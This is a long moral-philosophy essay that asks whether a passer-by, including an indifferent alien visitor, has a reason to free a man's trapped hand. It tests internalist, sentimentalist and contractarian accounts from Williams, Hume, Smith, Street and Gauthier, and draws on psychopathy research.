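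Finlay reads Williams differently, as explaining what the word "reason" means. To call a fact a reason for someone is to say that it explains why he would act if he deliberated soundly. Nothing can explain a person's action independently of his dispositions, so external reasons are impossible. This reading avoids the slide between two senses of "could", but an opponent can instead define a reason as what explains why an act is the thing to do. The man's pain might explain why lifting the handle is the thing to do, even for a visitor that will never see this.

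Opponents of internalism also compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. A husband who has clear evidence that his wife is having an affair has a reason to believe it, however much he wishes it were false. If evidence can be a reason regardless of what anyone wants, it seems arbitrary to deny that pain can be one too. Internalists can reply that belief by its nature aims at truth, whereas action aims at satisfying the agent's desires. This would explain the difference, but philosophers who think some ends are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them will reject this description of action.

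*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that showing that an argument for internalism is invalid does not show what is wrong with its conclusion. The defender of external reasons still has to explain to Williams what the visitor would be getting right if it came to see the man's pain as a reason, and how it could come to see this other than by luck or persuasion.

### The cruel husband

On Williams's view, the last visitor has no reason to open the door unless doing so would serve some other purpose it has. It knows the facts, so it is not making a mistake like the gin drinker's, and however vividly it imagines the pain, nothing in its S is engaged. Williams leaves open how "there is a reason" is related to "ought", so unlike Harman he need not deny that the visitor ought to stop.

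The same reasoning applies to human beings. In a later paper, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1989), Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly. When someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, he asks what it is, and he doesn't care about any of the answers. If he is what Williams calls a hard case, no sound deliberation would bring him to care. In that case, Williams holds, we can still sincerely call him cruel or selfish, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to treat her better.

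Many readers find this harder to accept about the husband than about the visitor. One explanation is that we doubt many such husbands exist. Williams makes a similar point about a man who needs medicine but denies any interest in his health. We still say he has a reason to take it, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. Similarly, the husband probably wants somebody's respect, perhaps even his wife's. Williams thinks blame can make use of this desire. Blaming the husband may give him a reason to change that he would otherwise have lacked. Critics answer that blame should depend on what he deserves, not on whether it works.

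In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) argues that people are often neither hard cases nor simply confused. In E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Henry Wilcox refuses to let his wife Margaret's sister spend a night in a family house because the sister has had a lover. Henry was unfaithful to his first wife. Margaret furiously demands that he see the connection, and he accuses her of blackmail. According to Bagley, anger like hers makes sense when the offender could reason soundly to the conclusion we want, but could also reason soundly to a different one. It may then be indeterminate how much weight the neglected consideration has for him. When Margaret decides that Henry cannot be persuaded, her anger stops and she prepares to leave him.

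This makes Williams's view easier to accept in ordinary life, because it allows a husband's reasons to be unsettled until someone confronts him. It doesn't help with a true hard case, or with the last visitor, which has no wish for our respect and no half-formed concern for us that anger could bring out.

### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Some philosophers accept that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent would want after deliberating, but deny that reasons therefore vary between agents. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holds that an agent has a reason to do what a fully rational version of himself would want him to do in his actual situation.

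The last few words of this formula matter because Smith treats the rational self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. Suppose a man has lost a game of squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent in the face if he crossed the court to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would not be angry and could cross the court safely, but that version would want the actual player to stay where he is.

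Smith claims that all fully rational agents, who know everything relevant and have resolved every conflict among their desires, would converge on the same desires about what to do, whatever desires they started with. The last visitor doesn't care about the man at the car now, but if its fully rational self would want it to open the door, as Smith's view allows, it has a reason to do so. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, traces Smith's disagreement with Williams to their different accounts of deliberation. Smith thinks deliberating includes trying to fit one's desires into a more coherent and unified whole, so it can greatly change what an agent wants.

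Richard Joyce, who otherwise accepts this account of reasons, objects that the desires an agent ends up with still depend on the ones he starts with. A woman who cares about her friends' pain but not about strangers' may reflect on why her friends' pain matters to her, find the distinction hard to defend, and extend her concern. But if the visitor mainly wants to chart all the Earth's rivers, making its desires more coherent might lead it to include lakes or the rivers of other planets. It has no concern for anybody's pain that it could extend to the man.

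Smith can point out that human beings often come to agree on moral questions after argument. But they all start with broadly similar desires, so their agreement is weak evidence about beings that start with very different ones. Smith's position is also riskier than Williams's, because on Smith's view nobody has any reasons at all if fully rational agents would not converge. If the visitor remained indifferent even when fully rational, then we, like the visitor, might have no reason to open the door.

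### Deriving a reason to help from any desire

Mark Schroeder, an American philosopher, has a different strategy in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He accepts that every reason depends on an actual desire, but he suggests that some actions would serve any desire. Everyone would then have a reason to do them, and because each of a person's desires would support that reason, losing one desire would not remove it.

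On his definition, roughly, a fact R is a reason for an agent to do A if the agent desires p and R helps explain why doing A would promote p. The standard for promotion is very low, since an act promotes p if it makes p more likely than doing nothing would.

We can apply Schroeder's definition to the visitor with the river chart. Let R be the fact that the man's hand is painfully trapped, A the act of lifting the handle, and p the completion of the chart. Suppose the visitor has a 60% chance of finishing the chart if it walks on. If it lifts the handle, its chance rises to 60.01%, because the freed and grateful man might tell it about a stream behind the next hill. If the man were not trapped, lifting the handle would do nothing for the chart, so R is part of what explains why A promotes p. By this definition, the man's plight is a reason for the visitor to help him. The visitor would have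 such a reason with almost any other project too, because a person with two working hands could be of some use to it. If the visitor wanted to build a perfect pyramid, for example, the freed man might be able to tell it where to find stone.

An obvious objection is that this reason is too weak. The visitor gains one chance in ten thousand, and it might lose more by stopping for a few seconds. We expected a man's agony to be a strong reason when he is so easy to help. Schroeder replies that the weight of a reason depends on how much weight it would be correct to give it in deliberation, not on how strong the desire is or how much the act promotes it. He explains this correctness by appeal to further reasons. But those reasons must also come from desires, and it is hard to see why a desire to chart rivers would make it correct for the visitor to give great weight to a stranger's pain.

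Critics also think it is the wrong kind of reason. If the visitor explained that it had opened the door for the sake of its chart, we would think it had missed the point. Schroeder has a good answer to this version of the objection. When a driver stops at a red light, the driver's reason is the light, and the traffic laws explain why the light is a reason to stop. Likewise, Schroeder thinks the visitor's reason is the man's plight, and the desire for a chart only explains why his plight is a reason.

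This answer still makes the visitor's reason depend on the man's usefulness. Suppose he is dying and will never speak or act again, so that freeing him could not affect the chart. His pain would be just as bad, but the visitor's reason would have disappeared. The method can also produce unwelcome reasons, such as a reason to hurt the man. If the visitor pushed the door harder, the man's screams might attract a crowd, and someone in it might know a great deal about rivers.

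In the encyclopedia, Schroeder and Finlay describe a defence against such strange reasons. A person who wants to drink a saucer of mud may have a reason to do so, but one so slight that we would normally say there was none. But this defence would apply equally well to the visitor's reason to open the door, so Schroeder needs to show that the reason to help is weighty and the reason to hurt is not.

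Schroeder and Finlay themselves think it is reasonable to be pessimistic about deriving all ordinary moral reasons from the agent's desires. Some possible agents would probably have no desire that supported keeping promises to people too weak to retaliate, and others would have none that supported confessing to a crime for which someone else had already been convicted.

### Idealising the agent further

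One could also keep Williams's framework but require more of the person deliberating. Stephen Darwall proposes that an agent's reasons depend on what would move him if he were vividly aware of everything relevant. Richard Brandt suggested that the agent's desires should first go through a kind of "cognitive psychotherapy". John McDowell bases reasons on what would move an ideally virtuous person.

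Vivid awareness might change the mind of a passer-by who had avoided looking at the man's face. But a sadist can be vividly aware of someone's pain and enjoy it, and the last visitor can be just as aware of it and feel nothing. Psychotherapy of this kind may remove desires that depend on mistakes or confusion, but the visitor's indifference need not depend on either.

McDowell's proposal gives the result that most people want, because a virtuous visitor would open the door. However, it does so by including concern for suffering in the description of the ideal agent. Someone who doubts that the visitor has a reason to help will also doubt that its reasons are whatever would move a virtuous person. Defining a fully rational agent as one who is moved by all the reasons he has would be even less informative, since everybody could accept this definition and still disagree about what those reasons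 are.

Williams raised another difficulty for McDowell: people's faults give them reasons that virtuous people don't have, as with the bad-tempered squash player. Smith's adviser avoids this problem but raises a question that the encyclopedia credits to Bedke: why would a fully rational version of an agent have any desires about what the actual agent does? The fully rational visitor might be interested in other things.

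The visitor can therefore satisfy any of these ideals and remain indifferent if it includes only information, imagination and consistency. If the ideal also includes concern for others, its defenders need an argument that every agent's reasons depend on it. Kantian philosophers have tried to supply one by starting from what it is to be an agent.

### A perfectly coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that all such attempts fail, and that we can accept the result. According to her constructivism, an agent has reason to do whatever follows from his own judgments about reasons, together with the non-moral facts. One of these judgments is mistaken if it fails by the standards set by the others, but nothing outside his point of view can make the whole set mistaken. Human beings have many of the same reasons because they start from similar values. Their values are similar because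 they happen to share a nature and many of the same circumstances.

Allan Gibbard, also an American philosopher, tested this kind of view with a disturbing case, a coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is not mistaken about the facts, and his aims are consistent. In Street's view, this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people. If he walked past the car, the man's pain would be a reason for him to leave the door shut. Street calls such agents ideally coherent eccentrics. Another example is a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, and Street accepts that he has reason to go on counting.

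Street defends her conclusion about Caligula in three ways. First, the description is so demanding that no actual human being is likely to meet it. The real emperor surely cared about other things too, such as his own safety, and some of his values probably conflicted with his cruelty. Her theory therefore does not imply that real torturers have conclusive reason to torture. Second, she thinks our intuitions would change if we imagined a coherent Caligula in full detail. He would be a creature very unlike us, and his reasons might seem less surprising. Third, Caligula's reason to torture us gives us no reason to let him, and we can lock him up for reasons of our own.

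These points clear up some misunderstandings but do not answer the main objection. Many people think that a victim's agony counts against torturing him, whoever the torturer is, and they may still think so after reading an accurate description of an alien mind. Street can explain why we judge Caligula by our own values, but she cannot say that he is overlooking a reason.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a problem that affects ordinary agents. Suppose a passer-by judges that he must always help people in pain and also that he must never touch another person's car. If he sees someone in pain inside a stranger's car, he cannot act on both judgments. The paper argues that constructivists such as Street are committed to the implausible view that an agent with conflicting judgments has no reason for any of his options. We would normally say that this man has a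 reason to open the door and perhaps a weaker one not to.

Street also uses her eccentrics to argue against philosophers who believe in moral truths that are independent of everyone's values. If there are such truths, she argues, we should expect to be as bad at recognising them as Caligula or the grass-counter, much as someone with one lottery ticket should expect to lose. This argument is related to her better-known one about evolution. Richard Chappell replies in *Moral Lottery* (2011) that we give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how lotteries work, but have no comparable grounds for giving every coherent system of values the same chance of being true. This seems right, though it will not reassure anyone who was already unsure whether such truths exist.

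### Future Tuesday Indifference

The British philosopher Derek Parfit objected to tracing all reasons to desires by imagining a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares what happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will be his. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody.

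Parfit considered this preference plainly irrational. If it is, a person can be irrational without being mistaken about the facts or inconsistent in his aims. Parfit would say that the agony itself gives the man a reason to choose Wednesday, even though he doesn't now care about it. Williams cannot agree unless something else in the man's S supports that choice. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Williams holds that even prudence binds only people with a prudential psychology.

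Street replied with *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street argues that if the man's attitude changes at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday he arranges the operation, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. This is almost like one person imposing pain on another, so it is hard to tell what we are objecting to. Street therefore imagines someone whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. "Indy", as Chappell calls him, is detached from pain on Tuesdays, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, his preference for Tuesday operations begins to look sensible.

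Chappell objects that Indy's case differs from Parfit's. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain no longer bothered him. So his preference may depend on how pain feels rather than on what day it is. To test this, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will ensure that the Tuesday suffering feels as bad as it would on any other day, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

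Street's example is much less persuasive once the two experiences are equally bad. She could still accept that the man who chooses Tuesday is just another coherent eccentric. Chappell's only further objection is the intuition that the choice is irrational. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* notes that appeals to intuitions about cases do not convince people who lack them. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder makes the related complaint that Parfit's strategy requires him to show that those who seem to disagree with him either lack the relevant concepts or do not really accept their own views. These opponents include philosophers as careful as Williams.

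Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, the man at the car needs a further argument, because Parfit's character ignores his own agony and the last visitor ignores someone else's. A thoroughgoing egoist could agree that everyone has a reason to avoid his own future pain but deny that anyone has a reason to relieve another's. The example would still show that an agent can have a reason he doesn't care about and could not reach by deliberating from what he does care about. The visitor's indifference alone would therefore not show that it has no reason to help.

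### The four beings beside the car

For Williams and Street, the human raised in isolation has a reason to open the door if his sympathy, or anything else he values, would lead him to do so after sound deliberation. He doesn't need a community to have this reason. The sympathetic visitor has a reason on the same basis, even though it is not human. Neither has to feel sympathy at that moment, because Williams counts what they would come to want if they paid attention.

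The human without empathy might still have a reason to stop. He may have adopted a rule about helping people, or he may want the trapped man's gratitude. A wish to look good to others would give him little reason, since nobody else is watching. If he has no such commitment or desire, he is a hard case like the cruel husband, and he has no reason to stop.

According to Williams or Street, the last visitor has no reason to lift the handle unless doing so would serve something it already values. It could have a reason if Smith were right that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, but he has not shown that they would. Schroeder can say that the visitor has a reason to help whenever a freed man might be useful to it, but the same method can also produce a reason to crush the man's hand.

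## Reasons that rest on human sympathy

For Williams, sympathy is one of many motivations that could give a passer-by a reason to open the door. Sentimentalists give feeling a larger role, because they hold that the difference between virtue and vice depends on how people feel about one another's characters. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, the best-known early defender of this view, thought that we tell virtue from vice by sentiment rather than reason. He traced most of these sentiments to sympathy.

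### From sympathy to moral judgment

In *Of the other virtues and vices*, the last part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the way feelings pass from one person to another, rather than pity. He compares this to the way movement spreads between strings under the same tension. We can't perceive another person's feeling directly, so we infer it from its causes or effects, and our idea of it then becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume says that watching the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons for a surgical operation would make him feel pity and terror before it began. Similarly, a passer-by who sees a man's face and trapped hand will think of his pain and begin to feel some distress.

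Hume admits that sympathy varies in a way that moral judgment does not. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same qualities in China as in England. He answers that we correct our feelings. If everyone judged only from his own position, people would constantly contradict one another, and themselves whenever their position changed. They could hardly discuss anyone's character. So we adopt "steady and general points of view", from which we ignore our own interests and consider how a person's character affects those who have dealings with him.

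We correct visual impressions in the same way. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful. A diligent servant may arouse warmer feelings in Hume than Marcus Brutus does in a history book. Hume does not conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would feel more warmly toward Brutus if he stood equally close to him.

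From this general point of view, we approve of four kinds of quality: those useful to other people, such as generosity; those useful to the person who has them, such as frugality; those agreeable to other people, such as wit; and those agreeable to the person who has them, such as a cheerful temper.

Well-being matters so much to Hume because each of these descriptions refers to somebody's benefit or pleasure. A useful quality is only a means to an end, and it can please us only if the end does. When we admire a stranger's skill in getting out of business difficulties, we gain nothing from his success, so Hume concludes that his success can please us only through sympathy with his happiness. Hume adds that the stranger's happiness concerns him no further than that "of every human, and indeed of every sensible creature". A judge who could not share anyone's pleasure or pain would have no feelings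 that the general point of view could correct.

Hume applies this account to character, and he counts a single action as virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality. A generous man in a dungeon is still generous though he can help nobody, just as a well-designed house is beautiful even if no one will ever live in it. So Hume would think no less of a passer-by who tried to help but failed through bad luck, though he would disapprove of the callousness of one who walked on because he didn't care.

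### The judge's feelings and the agent's

When a bystander condemns a passer-by for leaving the door shut, the bystander's feelings, once corrected, may determine whether the passer-by's indifference is a vice. But whether the passer-by has a reason to help may depend on his own feelings, if Williams is right that reasons depend on the agent's motivations. Hume's account of virtue and vice is mostly about the bystander. He does say that his motive for relieving people in distress is his "natural humanity", but this is a claim about what moves him, not about what reason he would have to help if he were not moved.

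Hume noticed that a person may dislike a house because its design is inconvenient for the owner, yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. The same person may find an enemy's fortifications beautiful and still wish them destroyed. So corrected sympathy can govern what a person says about a character without being strong enough to govern what he does.

A human bystander sees the last visitor walk past the car, considers how its indifference affects the man, and disapproves. The bystander can reach this verdict without supposing that the visitor shares human feelings or has even heard of them, so the verdict does not show that the visitor has a reason to stop. The visitor can know exactly what people think of its behaviour and not care.

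In his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. A guest who knows Foot's rule about third-person invitations recognises it. To be moved by it, he must also embrace it, which means, very roughly, that he wants to do as it requires. The visitor can likewise recognise the human norm against leaving people in pain without embracing it. Smith doubts that we should treat morality like etiquette here. He thinks that anyone who judges an act right will have some motivation to do it unless they are irrational. But even if Smith is right, his claim need not apply to the visitor, which can report what human beings call right without judging anything right itself.

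Hume's way of judging also becomes less certain when we apply it to another species. He says that we allow for some selfishness in people because we know it is inseparable from human nature. If we should allow for whatever is inseparable from a being's own nature, we might have to excuse completely a visitor whose species cannot care about others. The visitor is monstrous if we should allow only for as much selfishness as is normal in human beings. Hume was writing about human beings, so he did not need to choose between these standards. A sentimentalist who wants to condemn the visitor must judge it by what is normal for us.

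### Who are "we"?

The American philosopher David Lewis tied value to human responses more explicitly than Hume did. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), first published in 1989, Lewis begins with the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. More exactly, a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis calls this definition schematic because several terms still need explaining, including "valuing", "ideal" and "we".

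If a value is defined as whatever we would value under ideal conditions, the choice of "we" matters most for beings outside human life. Suppose a chemical in the water removed everybody's sympathy, and people came to enjoy cruelty however carefully they reflected on it. If "we" means whoever is doing the valuing, cruelty would then have become a value. Most people would rather say that human beings had become worse. A defender of the definition can say this too by fixing "we" to people as they actually are now. Cruelty would then still be bad after the chemical took effect, and whatever creatures lived on other planets, because those people would not value it under ideal conditions.

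Fixing "we" in this way lets humans evaluate any being. The definition does not mention the dispositions of the creature being evaluated, so our verdict does not depend on whether the visitor would agree. We can likewise measure a snake correctly in feet, a unit named after a body part that snakes lack. But our verdict can be correct without giving the visitor a reason to act on it.

We can move from value to a reason for the visitors only if we add the principle that every agent has a reason to promote what human beings are disposed to value. The definition does not include this principle, which looks much less attractive when the roles are reversed. Suppose that, under ideal conditions, the visitors would value a complete chart of the Earth's rivers. Hardly anyone would conclude that this alone gives human beings a reason to help finish it. If it doesn't, we need to explain how human dispositions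 could give the visitors reasons.

This is one part of the charge that the theory is parochial, and the other part concerns truth. The visitors could define their own word for value by reference to themselves. We would then truly say that relieving the man's pain has value, while they truly said, in their word, that it does not, and we would not be contradicting each other. This will not satisfy someone who thinks the visitors are overlooking something important, since according to the theory they have overlooked only a fact about human beings.

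A sentimentalist can fairly reply that anyone who evaluates anything must use some standard, and that using a human one does not mean favouring humans. Sympathy, as Hume describes it, extends to every creature that can feel, so people could condemn a man who tortured a visitor just as they condemn a visitor who ignores a man. This reply seems to me to answer those who suspect the theory of human selfishness, but it doesn't show that the visitor has a reason to stop ignoring the man.

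Differences among humans also pose a difficulty. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what we should say if the people covered by "us" turn out not to share the same responses. "People as they are" includes some who seem to have very little sympathy. If a value requires everyone's agreement, a few such people could prevent kindness from being a value. If we exclude them because they lack sympathy, "we" means only those who feel as most of us do, rather than all human beings, and a kind nonhuman visitor would seem to have a better claim to belong than a callous human.

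### The evidence from psychopathy

Hume thought that any feeling that moves one person can move everyone else to some degree. He imagines a ship in a storm, so close to the shore that a spectator can see the horror on the sailors' faces and hear their cries. He says no one is so savage as to enjoy the sight or resist compassion. People with psychopathy seem to be the exception.

Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, describes psychopathy as marked by callousness, little capacity for remorse, superficial charm, proneness to boredom and poor control of behaviour. He attributes the callousness to a failure of early learning. When a child hits another child, the victim's sadness and fear normally act as a punishment, and the child comes to associate hitting with something unpleasant. A parent's slap works less well because it comes only when the parent is there,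 and the child may learn to fear the parent instead of the hitting. Blair reports that people with psychopathy show weaker bodily responses to sad and fearful faces, which he thinks results from a fault in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in such learning. Parenting that encourages empathy makes antisocial behaviour less likely in most children, but it did not do so in children with this emotional deficit.

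If Blair is right, people who don't respond to distress should have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. Psychologists test this by describing transgressions and asking whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher permitted it but that pulling hair would not. Blair gave this task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, were legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. They distinguished the two kinds of transgression poorly, especially when asked to imagine that no rule forbade the act.

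The patients' mistake was strange. Someone who sees the rule against hitting as just another rule should say that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. But *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that the patients tended to say that breaking any of the rules was unacceptable, whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed to get early release, but they may instead have regarded all rules as moral. The sample was also small, and later attempts to replicate the result only partly succeeded.

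In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested 109 offenders in prison with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside. They told participants that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of any rule, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

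Levy objects that the new format also changed the question. Blair had asked participants for their own judgment, whereas these offenders had to say what ordinary people would judge. An anthropologist can do this for a culture whose morality she rejects. The offenders also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier. And the emotional component of psychopathy did predict worse performance, as we would expect if Blair's explanation were right.

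*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. With so many participants, even a slight relation can be statistically significant, so the result gives little support to the idea that people with psychopathy are blind to morality.

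Other researchers have tried to separate what people judge acceptable from what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered questions about ten moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do harm for a greater good, but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable. This fits Smith's distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it, though the students were only reporting what they would do in imaginary situations. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some Americans whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's.

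None of these studies could show whether a person with psychopathy has a reason to help the man at the car. If the person knows that leaving the man there is wrong, they recognise a rule, as the departing member recognises the smoking-room rule. If they don't know it, they may still have a reason they fail to see. Levy, summarising Blair's explanation, writes that such people fail to see that suffering is a reason against inflicting harm. That description assumes suffering is a reason for them, which a sorting task could not establish.

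The findings matter more if Williams is right, because weak responses to distress are evidence about which motivations an agent has. But psychopathy comes in degrees, and a weak response is not the same as none. We also can't infer a lack of sympathy from a criminal record. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues analysed 477 research records covering 142,692 people. Antisocial groups scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than comparison groups on understanding what others feel, but only 0.11 lower on sharing those feelings. Many offenders may therefore have plenty of sympathy that sound deliberation could draw on.

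### Sympathy beside the car

The human raised in isolation has never had to discuss anyone's character, so he may never have learned to correct his feelings by taking a general point of view. He hardly needs that correction here, because the man is right in front of him. So if sympathy can supply a reason, he has one.

The sympathetic visitor has a reason on the same basis, though its sympathy might mislead it. Hume's strings respond to one another because they are under the same tension, and people can read one another's feelings because they express them in similar ways. A visitor whose own species screamed with joy might be delighted by the noise from the car. It would still have a reason to lift the handle, because it would want to help if it knew what the screams meant. Williams's gin drinker has a reason not to drink from the bottle in much the same way.

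The last visitor does not make this mistake. Human judges can call its indifference a vice, and if they use "we" to mean people as they are, they can keep calling it a vice whatever the visitor thinks. But the visitor has no sympathy, so sympathy gives it no reason to open the door.

The same is true of the human without empathy, unless he still has some trace of sympathy that reflection could strengthen. Most people would probably condemn him more harshly than the visitor, since they expect better of a human being. But if the reason to help comes from sympathy, he doesn't have that reason just because other members of his species feel sympathy.

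## Reasons that rest on agreement for mutual advantage

Hume thought sympathy alone could not keep a society together. People care most about their families and friends, and their kindness to strangers is too weak to stop them from taking strangers' goods. He therefore traced justice, by which he meant mainly respecting property and keeping promises, to an arrangement that benefits everyone. Later philosophers have tried to derive much more of morality from mutual advantage. If they succeed, the passer-by may have a reason to free the man's hand because both do better in a society whose members help one another.

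### Two men in a boat

In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume asks why people who mostly care about themselves and their friends would leave other people's possessions alone. He answers that each person sees he would be better off if possessions were secure, so he is willing to leave his neighbour's goods alone if the neighbour does the same. When two neighbours know that they are both willing, they have what Hume calls a convention. They don't need to promise each other anything, just as two men can row a boat together without a promise, and Hume thinks that promising itself depends on a convention. He says that languages and money also developed gradually by convention, without promises.

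A single just act may leave a person worse off, and it may not help the public either. Hume's example is a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser. But Hume thinks the whole system of rules benefits everyone, because without it society would collapse, and even the worst position in society is better than that. This is doubtful, because someone starving next to a full granary may have little to lose if the rules that protect it collapse.

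The convention is useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*, Hume removes them one at a time. If nature gave us unlimited amounts of everything, nobody would divide it into mine and yours, just as nobody divides up the air. If we all cared as much about our neighbours as about ourselves, we would not need boundary markers between our fields. But after a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it, and a virtuous man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword. Justice is useful between these extremes, when goods are scarce but not desperately so, and people are selfish but can learn the advantages of restraint.

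Hume would say that leaving the man at the car in pain is a failure of humanity rather than of justice. But a similar convention could cover rescues. Suppose opening a door lowers the rescuer's well-being by 1 and raises the trapped person's by 100. Anyone who expects to need help about as often as he gives it will gain 99, on average, for each rescue he performs. A visitor whose hands can't be hurt by doors would lose 1 for each rescue without ever gaining the 100.

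### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume saw that his account leaves out the very weak. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property. They would have to give up anything we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them. He adds that this is plainly the relation between human beings and animals.

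Now suppose that visitors land on Earth and we are the creatures who cannot resist. By Hume's reasoning, the visitors are under no restraint of justice towards us, and we keep our homes only as long as they let us. A sympathetic visitor might still treat us gently. But the last visitor in our table has no sympathy, so Hume's account gives it no reason to spare us, though he could still call it cruel.

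Some of Hume's own examples are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over "Indians" tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Indians as to animals, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. "Imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong about their position. But if they were wrong only about how much stronger they were, then on his account a Europe with overwhelming power would have owed the Indians no justice. Hume could condemn such a Europe for cruelty, but not for stealing the Indians' land. Most of us would say that taking the land was theft, and that the victims' helplessness made it worse.

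### Keeping an agreement when cheating pays

Mutual advantage may not supply a reason even between equals. *Of Justice* explains why each person gains from a general practice of honesty, but a clever person could gain even more by cheating when nobody will find out. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who hopes to seem moral while secretly taking opportunities for immoral gain. Hume answers that the knave will lose his good character and peace of mind, but he admits that someone who feels the force of the knave's reasoning may find no answer convincing. Similarly, our passer-by could walk on today, when nobody is watching, and still expect others to help him tomorrow.

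In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tries to answer the knave without appealing to conscience. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever he would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep them too, even when he could gain by cheating, but he does not let known cheats exploit him. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers will usually do better, because other people can often tell who is trustworthy and will exclude those who are not.

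In an example with invented numbers, two people each get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers. They recognise one another 80 per cent of the time and cooperate when they do. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20 per cent of the time. In all other meetings both sides cheat.

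A constrained maximiser averages 1.8 when he meets his own kind and 0.8 when he meets a straightforward maximiser, or 1.3 overall. A straightforward maximiser averages 1.4 when he meets a constrained maximiser and 1 when he meets his own kind, or 1.2 overall, so constrained maximisers do better. But if straightforward maximisers could fool constrained maximisers 30 per cent of the time, they would average 1.3 and constrained maximisers only 1.25.

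Gauthier's argument therefore requires people to be fairly good at judging one another's sincerity. Humans may be, since they have had a lot of practice reading human faces. But we might have no idea whether a visitor from another planet was sincere. If it could seem trustworthy just as easily by pretending, it would gain nothing by being trustworthy.

Critics also object that the argument supports having a disposition to keep agreements, but not every act that comes from it. It may be in the knave's interest to be someone who keeps agreements, but he asks why he should keep this one when he is sure to get away with breaking it. Gauthier replies that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. I do not find this convincing as a general principle. If a tyrant will spare only those who sincerely intend to drink a mild poison tomorrow, we benefit from forming the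 intention, but once he has spared us, we seem to have no reason to drink.

### The rich, the poor and the strong

Harman's theory also depends on an agreement, but he thinks people can have a reason to keep it without calculating its benefits. According to Harman, people have a tacit agreement when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. He counts habits as intentions. Nobody needs to remember agreeing, because people agree for as long as they have these intentions. They may not be able to state the terms, just as the members of an orchestra cannot state everything they understand about playing together. Harman does not have to explain what motivates people to keep the agreement, because anyone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it.

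Harman supports this theory with a puzzle about harming and helping. Most people think that a surgeon must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although surgeons have a duty to help as many patients as they can. This would be hard to understand if morality came from sympathy, because five deaths are worse than one. Harman explains it by arguing that people of different wealth and strength arrived at our principles through implicit bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but a strong duty to help those in need would heavily burden the rich and strong and bring them little in return. So the parties compromised on a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. Harman says he is explaining our moral views without endorsing them.

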